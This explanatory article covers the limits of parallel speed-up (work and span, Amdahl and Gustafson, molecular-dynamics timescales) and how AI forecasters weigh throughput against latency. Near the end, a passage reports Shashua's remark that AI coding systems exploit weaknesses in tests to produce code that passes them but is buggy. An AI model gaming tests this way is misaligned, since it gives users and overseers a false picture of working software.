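# Can parallel computation solve hard problems instantly? Throughput, speed and sequential reasoning

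## Why does more hardware not always mean a faster answer?

Parallel computing is the use of many processors at the same time, on separate tasks or on parts of one task. Most of the growth in computing power since about 2005 has come from it, because the clock rate of a single processor stopped rising around then. AI companies train and run their models on very large numbers of chips, and they can set thousands of copies of one model to work at once. Extra processors speed up some problems almost in proportion to their number but hardly help with others, so even a very large number of chips would not let an AI system solve every hard problem almost instantly. The speedup depends on how many steps of the computation must wait for the result of an earlier step.

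"Speed" can mean throughput or latency. Throughput is how much work a system completes per unit of time, across all its tasks. Latency is the elapsed time from the start of one task to its answer. A second oven doubles the number of loaves a bakery can bake in a day, but each loaf still takes just as long to bake.

To find what limits latency, computer scientists draw a computation as a graph. In *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025), each instruction is a point, with an arrow to every instruction that needs its result. The work, W, is the total number of points. The serial depth, D, which Westrick calls "span", is the number of points on the longest path along the arrows. Speed-up is the time a task takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many.

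A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models first write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that they can read back as they work toward an answer. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a code interpreter or messages to other agents. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a single chain of thought is a long path in a graph like Westrick's, no matter how many other chains the same hardware produces at the same time.

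### Same work, different depth

Two computations of almost the same size can benefit very differently from extra processors. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but processors can do many of them at the same time. In the first round, 512 processors add the numbers in pairs. In the second, 256 processors add the 512 results in pairs, and after ten rounds one number remains. So W is 1,023 and D is 10. The second computation applies a function f to a starting value, then applies f to the result, and so on, 1,024 times. Each application needs the result of the previous one, so W and D are both 1,024 and a second processor would have nothing to do.

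Aalto University's *Independence and dependence*, a text for programming students, traces the difference to associativity. Addition, unlike subtraction, is associative, which means (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). The additions in a sum can therefore be grouped as a tree, even though programmers often write them as a loop that adds each number to a running total and looks just as sequential as the repeated function.

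The contrast holds only if f is unstructured. If f adds 3, then 1,024 applications add 3,072, so a single addition can replace them all. If f multiplies by a fixed matrix, ten squarings give the 1,024th power of the matrix. A shortcut exists whenever two applications of f can be combined into one operation that is about as short to write down and as quick to apply as f itself. Nobody knows how to do this for a function that scrambles its input thoroughly, and complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some problems have no fast parallel method on any feasible number of processors.

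Shortcuts can also be hard to spot. Westrick gives the example of finding the maximum prefix sum of the list 1, −2, 0, 3, −1, 0, 2, −3, which is the largest total that one can reach by adding from the start and stopping somewhere. If two processors take half the list each and report only the best prefix sum of their half, the results can't be combined, because the best stopping point may lie in the second half, and its total then includes the whole of the first. They can be combined if each processor also reports the total of its half. The left half has a best prefix sum of 2 and a total of 2, and the right half has a best prefix sum of 1, so the answer is the larger of 2 and 2 + 1, which is 3. Each half can be split again in the same way, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Depth therefore depends on the method, and a task that looks sequential may only lack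 a better one.

### How far p processors can go

Suppose that every operation takes one unit of time and that T is the running time on p processors. Then, under a schedule that wastes no opportunity,

max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D.

The lower bound on T follows from two facts. First, p processors complete at most p operations per unit of time, so W operations take at least W/p units. Second, the D operations on the longest path must run one after another, so T is at least D for any number of processors.

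The upper bound, W/p + D, requires a greedy schedule, which never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run. *More Multithreaded algorithms* (Pollett, 2015) presents the proof, which goes back to a 1974 theorem of Brent. Each time unit is either complete, with all p processors busy, or incomplete. There can be at most W/p complete units because each uses up p of the W operations. In an incomplete unit, the processors run every operation that is ready, including the first remaining operation on every longest remaining path. This reduces the remaining depth by one, so there can be at most D incomplete units. The upper bound is never more than twice the lower bound, and *Algorithm Theory* (Kuhn, 2019) gives a slightly tighter upper bound of (W − D)/p + D.

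Summing 1,024 numbers takes between 32 and 42 units of time on 32 processors, between 10 and 12 on 512, and still 10 on a million. For the repeated function, W equals D, so Kuhn's form of the bound gives exactly 1,024 units however many processors are used. Speed-up cannot exceed W/D, which is about 102 for the sum and 1 for the repeated function. It stays roughly proportional to the number of processors only while that number is no larger than about W/D.

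None of this restricts throughput. If 1,024 processors each apply the repeated function to a different starting value, they finish all 1,024 chains in the time one processor takes to finish one. This raises throughput 1,024-fold without shortening the wait for any particular answer.

With p processors, the speed-up should not exceed p. One processor can imitate p processors by doing the work of each in turn, which takes about p times as long. If the parallel method were more than p times faster than the best sequential method, this imitation would be faster than the best sequential method, which is impossible. Engineers sometimes report larger speed-ups, usually because each added processor brings its own fast memory and data that overflowed one memory fits into many, because a parallel search happens to find the answer early, or because the sequential program in the comparison was not the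 best available. In *Unconventional Wisdom*, Akl (2018) defends a more unusual class of exceptions, in which the task itself has a deadline. In one example, n pieces of data arrive together and vanish after one unit of time. A machine with n processors reads them all, while a single processor reads only one and needs exponentially many steps to reconstruct the others. This result follows from how Akl sets up the task and has little bearing on problems whose data remain available.

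### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

People who plan real machines rarely know the full graph of a program. They more often know what share of the running time they can spread over processors. Call that share f, and let the whole program take one unit of time on one processor. On p processors the sequential part still takes 1 − f, and the rest takes f/p at best, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/p).

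If 95 per cent of the work can run in parallel (f = 0.95), ten processors give a speed-up of 6.9 and a hundred give 16.8. A thousand give 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. The parallel part of the running time, f/p, shrinks towards zero as the number of processors p grows, but the sequential part stays at 0.05, so the speed-up never reaches 20. Going from a hundred processors to a thousand saves less than one per cent of the original running time.

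The limit that sequential work places on parallel speedup is known as Amdahl's law, although the paper behind it contains no equation. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, argued from the programs of the day, in which about 40% of executed instructions were "housekeeping", the management of data. He thought this housekeeping was sequential by nature, and that a dedicated machine might halve its share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Parallel hardware could then speed up a program by at most five to seven times. He concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. The 40% figure described software in the 1960s, and later programs have come far below it, but the same arithmetic still applies to whatever share remains sequential.

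In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported results that seemed to contradict it. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics applications, with sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such shares, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021. The speed-ups were larger because the problems had grown with the machine. Scientists with a larger computer usually refine the grid or add detail until the run fills the time they have, rather than rerun the old calculation to get it sooner. This increases the parallel part of the work but hardly changes the sequential part, such as loading the program.

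Gustafson held the running time fixed and let the problem grow with the number of processors. Suppose a run on p processors spends a share s of its time on sequential work. A single processor would take s + (1 − s)p times as long to solve the same problem. This ratio is the "scaled" speed-up. With s = 0.05 and p = 1,000, it is about 950.

Amdahl's speed-up of 19.6 and Gustafson's of 950 both assume "5% sequential", but Amdahl's 5% is a share of the running time on one processor, and Gustafson's is a share of the running time on a thousand. The sequential part of Gustafson's larger problem would take up only about one part in 19,000 of a single-processor run. Putting that figure into Amdahl's formula also gives 950, so the two calculations are mathematically consistent. Amdahl's gives how much sooner an existing problem will be finished, and Gustafson's gives how much more a user can compute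 in the same time. Amdahl's therefore applies to somebody who wants the answer to a particular hard problem sooner.

Engineers now measure both, as strong scaling (fixed problem) and weak scaling (problem grows with the machine). *Train for Accuracy, Execute at Scale* (2026) tested a simulation of atoms on up to 64 graphics processors. With the total fixed at about a million atoms, efficiency at 64 processors was 45.8%, a speed-up of about 29 times. With the number of atoms per processor fixed, efficiency was 87.9%. The gap was smaller in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), which ran a quantum-mechanical calculation on a silicon crystal of 5.2 million atoms. Using twenty times as many nodes cut the time for one iteration from 68.8 seconds to 4.2, a speed-up of about sixteen times. When the crystal also grew twentyfold, efficiency was 96.6%, but an iteration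 took 71.2 seconds, so the larger machine handled a larger problem without finishing sooner.

### The cost of communication

The formulas above assume that moving data takes no time. But processors that share a task must exchange results, and the time a message takes does not shrink as processors are added. Suppose a step needs 10 microseconds of messages and 1,000 microseconds of computing that divides perfectly among processors. A hundred processors finish it in 20 microseconds, 50 times faster than the 1,000 microseconds one processor would take alone. Ten thousand finish it in 10.1 microseconds, which is 99 times faster, and the gain stays below 100 however many are added. Real networks often do worse, because more processors also mean more messages and more waiting for the slowest processor.

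Amdahl gave the example of two processors sharing one memory. They would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one processor, because of the extra switching, but would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance, because they would interfere with each other. Communication still limits the gain in many cases. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) summarises experiments in which Lawrence and colleagues ran simulations of up to 32 million atoms on one to ten graphics processors. They concluded that communication bandwidth, not raw computing power, limited the gain. One of the two software packages they compared did not scale well beyond three processors.

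When calculations get faster, communication between processors takes up a larger share of the running time. *Full-cycle device-scale simulations of memory materials with a tailored atomic-cluster-expansion potential* (2025) describes a way to calculate the forces between atoms that is over 400 times as efficient as an older one. With the new method, a simulation of 100,000 atoms on more than 128 nodes spent about 30% of its processor time on communication, because there was so little calculation to do between messages.

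### A millisecond of molecular dynamics

Scientists have used parallel hardware for decades to run molecular dynamics, the simulation of matter atom by atom. The program computes the force on every atom from the positions of its neighbours, moves each atom for a very short interval, and repeats. Swinburne (2024) explains in *ParSplice* that the steps must be short enough to resolve atomic vibrations at terahertz frequencies, which limits them to a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Processes that pass through several intermediate states can take microseconds to milliseconds. At 2 femtoseconds a step, one simulated millisecond takes 10⁻³ / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps. Processors can divide the atoms within a step among themselves, but the steps must run one after another because each starts from the positions that the previous one produced.

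At 1,000 steps a second, a realistic rate for a large supercomputer, those 5 × 10¹¹ steps would take nearly 16 years. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports tests of a widely used simulation program on some of the world's largest machines, using up to 8,192 nodes. With two of the three models of atomic forces, the program reached about 1,000 steps a second at any problem size, given enough nodes. With the third, it never exceeded 100 steps a second.

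*Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) collects record speeds for simulations of particles back to 1964, when one step for 250 particles took 40 seconds. Until 2005 the records rose with the clock rate of processors. Since about 2010 they have hardly increased on general-purpose machines, while the largest simulations have grown to trillions of atoms. In the paper's tests, Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with more than 75,000 graphics dies, could simulate less than 0.3 microseconds per day. A single die reaches that limit on its own with a small system, so using the rest of the machine allows more atoms to be simulated but doesn't make the small simulation run faster.

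Two kinds of hardware have got past this ceiling. Anton 3, which D. E. Shaw Research built only for biomolecular simulation, has 64 specialised nodes. The Cerebras wafer-scale engine is a programmable chip as large as a silicon wafer allows, with 850,000 cores. A message passes between neighbouring cores in one clock cycle. Stan Moore, one of the researchers, told Sandia Lab News that delays such as the time to send a message across a network limit the timescales that current supercomputers can reach, and that the wafer greatly reduces those delays. In the first tests, the team gave each atom its own core and simulated 800,000 tantalum atoms at 699,000 steps a second. That was 457 times Frontier's rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip*.

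Perez and colleagues then spread the work for each atom over several cores. With four cores per atom, they reached 1.144 million steps a second for 200,000 atoms, the fastest rate they knew of on any platform. This was 63% faster than with one core per atom. The tantalum simulation ran slower with five or six cores per atom than with four.

The table compares these speeds with figures from two other sources. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Request for Proposals for Biomolecular Simulation Time on Anton* (2025) lists rates for Anton 3, and *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) describes a simulation with near-quantum accuracy on 12,000 nodes. The values in the last column are calculated by division.

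| Machine and system | Simulated time per day | Time for one millisecond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton 3, 92,196 atoms | 152.4 microseconds | about 7 days | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center |
| Anton 3, 1,066,628 atoms | 42.3 microseconds | about 24 days | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center |
| Anton 3, 8,533,024 atoms | 3.0 microseconds | about 11 months | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center |
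| Cerebras wafer, 200,000 tantalum atoms | about 100 microseconds | about 10 days | Perez and colleagues |
| Frontier, small systems | under 0.3 microseconds | over 9 years | Perez and colleagues |
| 12,000 nodes, 540,000 copper atoms, near-quantum accuracy | 0.149 microseconds | about 18 years | *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* |

The rows are not directly comparable. The Anton figures assume time steps of 2.5 femtoseconds, while the Cerebras figure assumes steps of 1 femtosecond, and the simulations use different kinds of models for atomic forces. The wafer also computed in single precision and Frontier in double, and several of Perez's co-authors work for Cerebras. But these differences do not explain a gap of more than 300 times between the wafer and Frontier. The copper simulation already had slightly less than one atom per core, so more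 nodes would mostly have added idle cores.

Perez and colleagues extrapolate from tests on 128 nodes that the whole of Frontier could process about 25 trillion atom-steps a second, roughly a hundred times as many as the wafer processes at its fastest setting. Yet Frontier advances any one simulation hundreds of times more slowly than the wafer does. Buyers outside physics have also begun to pay for speed on individual tasks. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a contract worth over $10 billion under which Cerebras will supply OpenAI with wafer-scale capacity, aimed in particular at serving long reasoning outputs with low latency.

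### Many short runs in place of a long one

Because throughput is plentiful, scientists have tried hard to use short trajectories in place of long ones. Sometimes many separate short runs are enough. *ACEMD* (2009) describes a distributed network of computers that produced thousands of nanosecond-long trajectories a day, which are useful for virtual screening of molecules, for instance. Other methods run many short or artificially biased simulations and use them to recover averages, such as the relative stability of two states. Perez and colleagues say these methods have been very successful at this, but point out that the methods corrupt the system's natural motion and so cannot show how it evolves over a long time.

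A million one-nanosecond simulations of a system, all started from the same point, add up to a millisecond of simulated time, but none of them shows the system after its first nanosecond. If a protein must pass through one shape to reach the next, it may not get beyond the first shape in any of these short runs.

ParSplice, which Perez and others published in 2016, gets around this for some systems. Swinburne explains that many materials spend long periods in one stable arrangement and then jump to another. Once the system has stayed in an arrangement for a short time, often only one or two picoseconds, its future effectively no longer depends on how it got there, and the chance that it remains for a further time t is exp(−kt) for some constant k. Any trajectory that ends in that arrangement can then continue with any other that begins in it. ParSplice uses thousands of processors to generate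 short segments at once and splices segments with matching ends into one long trajectory. The error from splicing shrinks exponentially as the minimum stay increases.

ParSplice can be inefficient because it has to predict which arrangements the long trajectory will visit, so that segments are ready when it gets there. Segments that start anywhere else are wasted. Prediction is easy when the system keeps returning to the same few arrangements before it moves on, as solids near equilibrium commonly do. In such cases, ParSplice has produced trajectories of microseconds with almost perfect use of the processors. Prediction is hard when the system keeps reaching arrangements it has never visited. Some slow processes, such as sluggish diffusion, also lack the clear separation between long stays and quick jumps that methods of this type depend on. Perez and colleagues call such dynamics extremely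 difficult to accelerate rigorously, even with advanced methods, and name them as a use for the wafer.

A newer idea is to train a generative model to skip many time steps at once, which would reduce the number of steps that must run one after another. *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough* (2025) mentions two attempts, and notes that nobody has yet shown they work at the scale of hundreds of millions of atoms.

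For now, long unbroken runs are scarce enough to ration. The Pittsburgh center, which offers outside researchers time on Anton 3, allows each investigator at most 9.1 machine-days and asks applicants not to propose trajectories that would finish in under an hour. Applicants must also explain why conventional machines would not be adequate. A National Academies committee judged the sixteenth round of requests in *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026).

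Four obstacles can keep more hardware from producing a faster answer, in AI systems as much as in physics. The first is a long chain of dependent steps. The second is an exponentially large search. Even if the search splits perfectly among processors, a million of them offset only about twenty doublings in the number of candidates. The third is coordination between workers, whether they are chips exchanging atomic positions or agents that exchange messages and must check one another's results. The fourth is waiting for events in the world, such as the growth of a cell culture or the course of a clinical trial. Computers don't set the pace of these events, so a research project that needs their results must wait weeks or years for them, however much hardware it has.

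## Who expects AI to solve hard problems almost at once, and who does not?

People who predict that AI will solve science's hardest problems may mean that it will solve more of them each year, solve each one sooner, or solve each one almost instantly. Solving more per year requires only higher throughput, while solving each one sooner requires lower latency. Solving each one almost instantly would require latency to fall to nearly zero for every problem.

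### Three kinds of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which gain from extra hardware in different ways. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a summary for a reading group on the book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) gives the example of a simulated brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could complete a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A million people who each work for one day put in about as many hours, but no line of thought runs longer than a day. A fast mind can reason through long chains quickly, but it still has to wait for the outside world. At 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would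 seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, following Bostrom, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains. Firms and academic communities are familiar, weaker examples. In the Lifeboat Foundation's paraphrase of Bostrom, they solve problems by breaking them into parts that people can pursue in parallel and verify independently. Bostrom's claim for collectives therefore depends on being able to divide problems in this way.

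The notes to *Superintelligence 5*, written by the reading group and not Bostrom, add that a collective needs more communication and can't produce any single item as fast as a comparable fast mind. In their example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little faster than one person would.

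Bostrom's remaining form, quality superintelligence, can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. Such a system might reduce serial depth by finding a method with fewer dependent steps, if one exists. For example, finding the maximum prefix sum of a list looks sequential, but the two halves of the list can be processed in parallel if each half's total is computed along with its maximum prefix sum.

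Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a large collective of slow minds might design a fast one. He called the tasks a system can do now its direct reach, and those it could do by first building something better its indirect reach. A collective stuck on a long chain of reasoning could therefore eventually get past it, but it would first have to spend time building a faster system.

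### From copies to speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the size of such a collective in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over the whole job of an AI researcher by about 2027 or 2028, when companies would have the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, Nvidia graphics processors from 2020. He calculated from 2024 prices that one A100 could produce about 33,000 tokens an hour, or roughly a trillion for all of them. He guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The processors' output would then be equivalent to nearly 200 million people thinking, or 100 million if half of the hardware went to experiments.

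That is a measure of throughput. It would be the same for 100 million copies at human speed and for a million copies at a hundred times human speed, although the fast copies would finish a long chain of reasoning a hundred times sooner. Aschenbrenner saw the difference and cited an estimate by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, that hardware running k³ copies of a model can instead run one copy k² times faster. With k = 5, the hardware for 125 copies runs a single copy 25 times faster but produces a fifth as many tokens in total.

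Aschenbrenner concluded that about a million copies could run at roughly a hundred times human speed. This looks about five times too high. He started from 100 million, which is a number of human-equivalents. Because he assumed that each copy already thinks five times as fast as a person, he should have started from 20 million copies. The error matters little in an estimate this rough. He also expected the copies to begin by making the model itself ten or a hundred times faster, and pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times faster than the original GPT-4 had a year earlier, with similar results on reasoning tests. He therefore forecast 100 million researchers at a hundred times human speed, each doing a year's work in a few days.

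He expected this workforce to make a decade of progress in AI algorithms within a year. He wrote that a million times more research effort would not make research a million times faster, because the copies would have to test their ideas by experiment and share a limited number of chips. He thought they could still get ten times as much out of those chips by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments well and trying ideas on small models first. He called an overnight "intelligence explosion" implausible. In his main forecast, going from automated AI researchers to vastly superhuman AI takes about a year, though it could take a few months or a few years.

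The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, which suggests that researchers without enough chips achieve little. Aschenbrenner replied that until recently most academics had not worked on language models, and that they lacked the laboratories' accumulated knowledge. Those differences may explain part of the gap, but they don't show how much an extra researcher adds when the number of chips stays the same.

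Aschenbrenner treated the shortage of chips as the main constraint. He assumed that copies of an AI would coordinate easily because they could share what they had read and perhaps even their internal states. In other sciences, he expected a billion superintelligent workers and their robots to do the next century's research in a matter of years, using simulation as much as possible. This assumes that they could avoid most of the waiting for real experiments.

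*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. The table compares two of the scenario's forecasts with Aschenbrenner's. The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third, and the last column is relative to progress by human researchers alone.

| Forecast | Workforce | Speed of each member | Workforce × speed | Pace of algorithmic progress |
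|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, soon after AI automates AI research | 100 million researchers | 100 times human | 10 billion | about 10 times |
| AI 2027, March 2027 | equal to 50,000 of the best coders | 30 times human | 1.5 million | 4 times |
| AI 2027, September 2027 | 300,000 researchers | about 50 times human | 15 million | about 50 times |

In every row, the speedup in progress is far smaller than the number of copies. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that can write any code but is still weak at deciding which experiments are worth running, so human researchers have to direct it. Between March and September, the number of copies multiplied by their speed grows tenfold, while the pace of progress grows more than twelvefold. More copies and higher speed alone would hardly produce such a jump if returns were diminishing, as they are in March. AI 2027 attributes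 it to a new model that is better at AI research than any human, which in Bostrom's terms is a gain in quality. Even then, the research speedup only roughly matches how much faster a single copy thinks than a human, because OpenBrain is short of chips for experiments.

In June 2027, halfway between the two forecasts, algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal but AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast. This assumes that half of normal progress comes from additional computing power, which grows no faster than before.

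These forecasts date from 2025. AI 2027 presents its pace of events in 2027 as roughly a median guess and allows that the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. According to a note added in July 2025, updates to the forecast had made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the idea that AI would solve hard problems literally at once in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His essay is about the years after "powerful AI" arrives, which he defined as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based that speed on the models of the time, which read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in perhaps twenty.

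Amodei thought two opposite predictions about such a system were wrong. One is that it would transform the world within seconds or days by solving every scientific, engineering and operational task almost immediately. He named nobody who holds this view. The other is that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He wrote that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias had raised this as a serious concern, though he did not think they fully believed it.

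Amodei's argument borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. He proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. His list of limiting factors starts with the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones. Data can also run short. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and smarter physicists might help mainly by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. The list also includes the laws of physics, as well as human laws and habits, such as the rules for clinical trials.

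Some systems are also too complex for anybody to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so enormous gains in computing power make forecasts only slightly longer. If errors double every day, for example, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only ten days.

Amodei expected these limits to loosen with time, because intelligence can also be used to reduce them. AI might replace an animal experiment with one on cells, or find ways to simplify clinical trials. But he doubted they would ever disappear completely, and he considered some, such as the laws of physics, absolute.

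He applied this reasoning to biology in most detail. He estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thought that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. First, the same few people tend to make them, which points to skill rather than luck. Second, many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Third, successful projects often began on small budgets or as afterthoughts, so a lack of money did not hold them back. He added that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so copies of an AI could pursue them in parallel.

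He predicted from this that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The evidence is thin, and he partly acknowledged this by calling the essay a set of guesses. He chose the examples himself, and a discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have required another tool first. If most discoveries depended on tools or on results from earlier experiments, more intelligence would speed up progress much less than he predicted.

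Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same rate as a hundred in one, but he doubted the latter because experiments and hardware take a certain time, and researchers must repeat the cycle a certain number of times to learn what nobody can deduce by logic. Parallel work can add to what each cycle yields but can't remove the cycles. This is the bound T ≥ D from the theory of parallel computing, with experiments in place of operations. He thought an effective drug might take about a year from start to finish, which leaves time for a few attempts in 5 to 10 years but hardly any for a second attempt in one.

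*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that technology would advance at a similar pace, "a century in a decade", once AI can substitute for human researchers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei returned to his image of a "country of geniuses" and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. He wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

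### What "solved" means in 2026

None of these authors defends "instantly" in the literal sense, and the boldest statements of 2026 don't clearly do so either. The most sweeping comes from Alex Wissner-Gross and Peter Diamandis, who host the podcast *Moonshots*. An opinion article in allAfrica in October 2026 attributes to them the view that just about everything is "solved", including mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, energy, disease, education and ageing. This account is second-hand, and the article's date of 2035 for fusion power and a cure for cancer comes from its writer's own thought experiment. The writer calls the assumption "unreasonably heroic" over ten years, and objects that an AI can discover a cancer drug but cannot make it appear in a clinic in Soweto. "Solved" here has to cover finding an answer, testing it and delivering it, and testing and delivery involve waits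 that more computing does not remove. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said more cautiously that advanced AI may even solve physics, according to Briefly.

In The Business Times' *Forget six fingers. AI’s bigger story is quantity* (2026), the founder of a Singapore investment firm argues that people have spent too long debating the quality of AI's work and that "the new story is quantity". He cites one laboratory that set about 10,000 agents to work on the equations of fluid flow in September and weeks later released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, each produced by a few hours of machine thinking. In his view, going from hundreds of results to thousands is "a matter of budget".

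This is mainly a prediction of more solved problems per year. A few hours per result would also be very fast, but a list of successes does not show how many other problems the model failed on, or how long those would take. The writer himself limits the method to problems that somebody can state precisely and whose answers a computer can score. He expects reviewers to be overwhelmed and calls the physical world "the last brake". He notes that one AI system proposed about 380,000 stable crystal structures, while all human experiments had found about 20,000.

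Noah Smith, an economics writer, is optimistic because of AI's speed and memory. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), he argues that language models have added roughly human skill with language and concepts to computers' much older strengths. An AI can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and work on a proof without rest, so he expects it to push research forward "in a big, big way". He thinks AI may never be much better than people at judgement and intuition. In another post on Noahpinion, he reports a more radical suggestion by the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work makes little difference. If Chollet is right, AI can't keep finding shorter routes to an answer by becoming smarter, and beyond some point, further gains would have to come from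 faster copies or from more of them.

Amnon Shashua, who founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye and now runs an AI start-up called doubleAI, comes closest to describing AI's parallel thought as unlimited. In a 2026 interview with Globes, he said that in mathematics AI can "simultaneously examine an infinite number of ideas". He also gave more modest figures of millions of directions and a week of continuous work. He argues that AI can take risks in mathematics because the field has a complete verifier. A program called Lean can check a formal proof with certainty, even one that no person fully understands. But his argument also depends on a successful idea being among the millions the system tries, and running more copies can't guarantee that when the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

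Shashua did not extend the claim to other fields. He said that software has no complete check, so an AI that can't determine the real goal exploits weaknesses in the tests and produces code that passes them but is full of bugs. Globes also reported that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took an announced proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a sign that AI would soon surpass people in almost every field, although mathematicians had not finished verifying many of the recent proofs. Shashua thought that chemistry, physics and biology were still well short of that point because they lack fast and complete ways to check results. He could not estimate when that would change, saying it might take years or only two months.

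## Are some problems impossible to speed up with parallel hardware?

Some problems are believed to have no fast parallel method. No one has proved this, but cryptographers have built working systems that rely on it. The main evidence is that people have searched for such methods for decades without finding them. This evidence warrants some caution, because many tasks that looked sequential have turned out not to be.

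### Chains that only look sequential

Parallel hardware can greatly speed up some tasks that seem sequential, such as finding the end of a chain of items. Suppose a million items are scattered in memory and each holds a pointer, the address of the next one. A single processor starting at the first item reaches the last by following 999,999 pointers one after another, because each address is stored in the item before. With one processor per item, a method called pointer doubling takes only twenty rounds. In each round, every processor looks up the item that its own item points to and copies that item's pointer over its own. In a chain of eight items from A to H, A's pointer leads to B at the start, to C after one round, to E after two and to H after three. The distance a pointer spans doubles each round until it reaches the end of the chain, so twenty rounds are enough for a million items,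 since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Pointer doubling takes twenty rounds of a million look-ups each, so it raises the work W from one million operations to twenty million while reducing the serial depth D from a million to twenty. With ten processors, it would take about two million units of time, twice as long as following the chain one step at a time. It is faster only with more than about twenty processors, and with a million it is 50,000 times faster.

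The same doubling produces running totals, or prefix sums. In the first round, each processor adds the number immediately to the left to its own, which turns the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 into 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 14, 11, 8. In the second round it adds the number two places to the left, and in the third the number four places to the left. The list is then 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25, 31, the eight running totals.

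Parallel hardware can also speed up long addition, though this is less obvious because a carry from the last digit can change every other digit, as in 999,999 + 1. Each position either produces a carry, passes one on or stops it, and two neighbouring positions taken together also do one of these three things. A circuit can therefore combine positions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the time to add two n-digit numbers grows only with the logarithm of n.

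Pointer doubling works even on a function that scrambles its input, if it has few possible inputs. If f maps each of a million values to one of the same million, a table of f is a list of a million pointers, and twenty rounds of doubling give the result of applying f more than a million times. If f scrambles 256-bit numbers, the table needs 2²⁵⁶ entries, or about 10⁷⁷. The same limit applies to programs in general. A program with s bits of memory has 2^s possible states, each leading to one next state, so doubling over a table of all the states would simulate T steps in about log T rounds. But a program with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

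### P, NC and the circuit value problem

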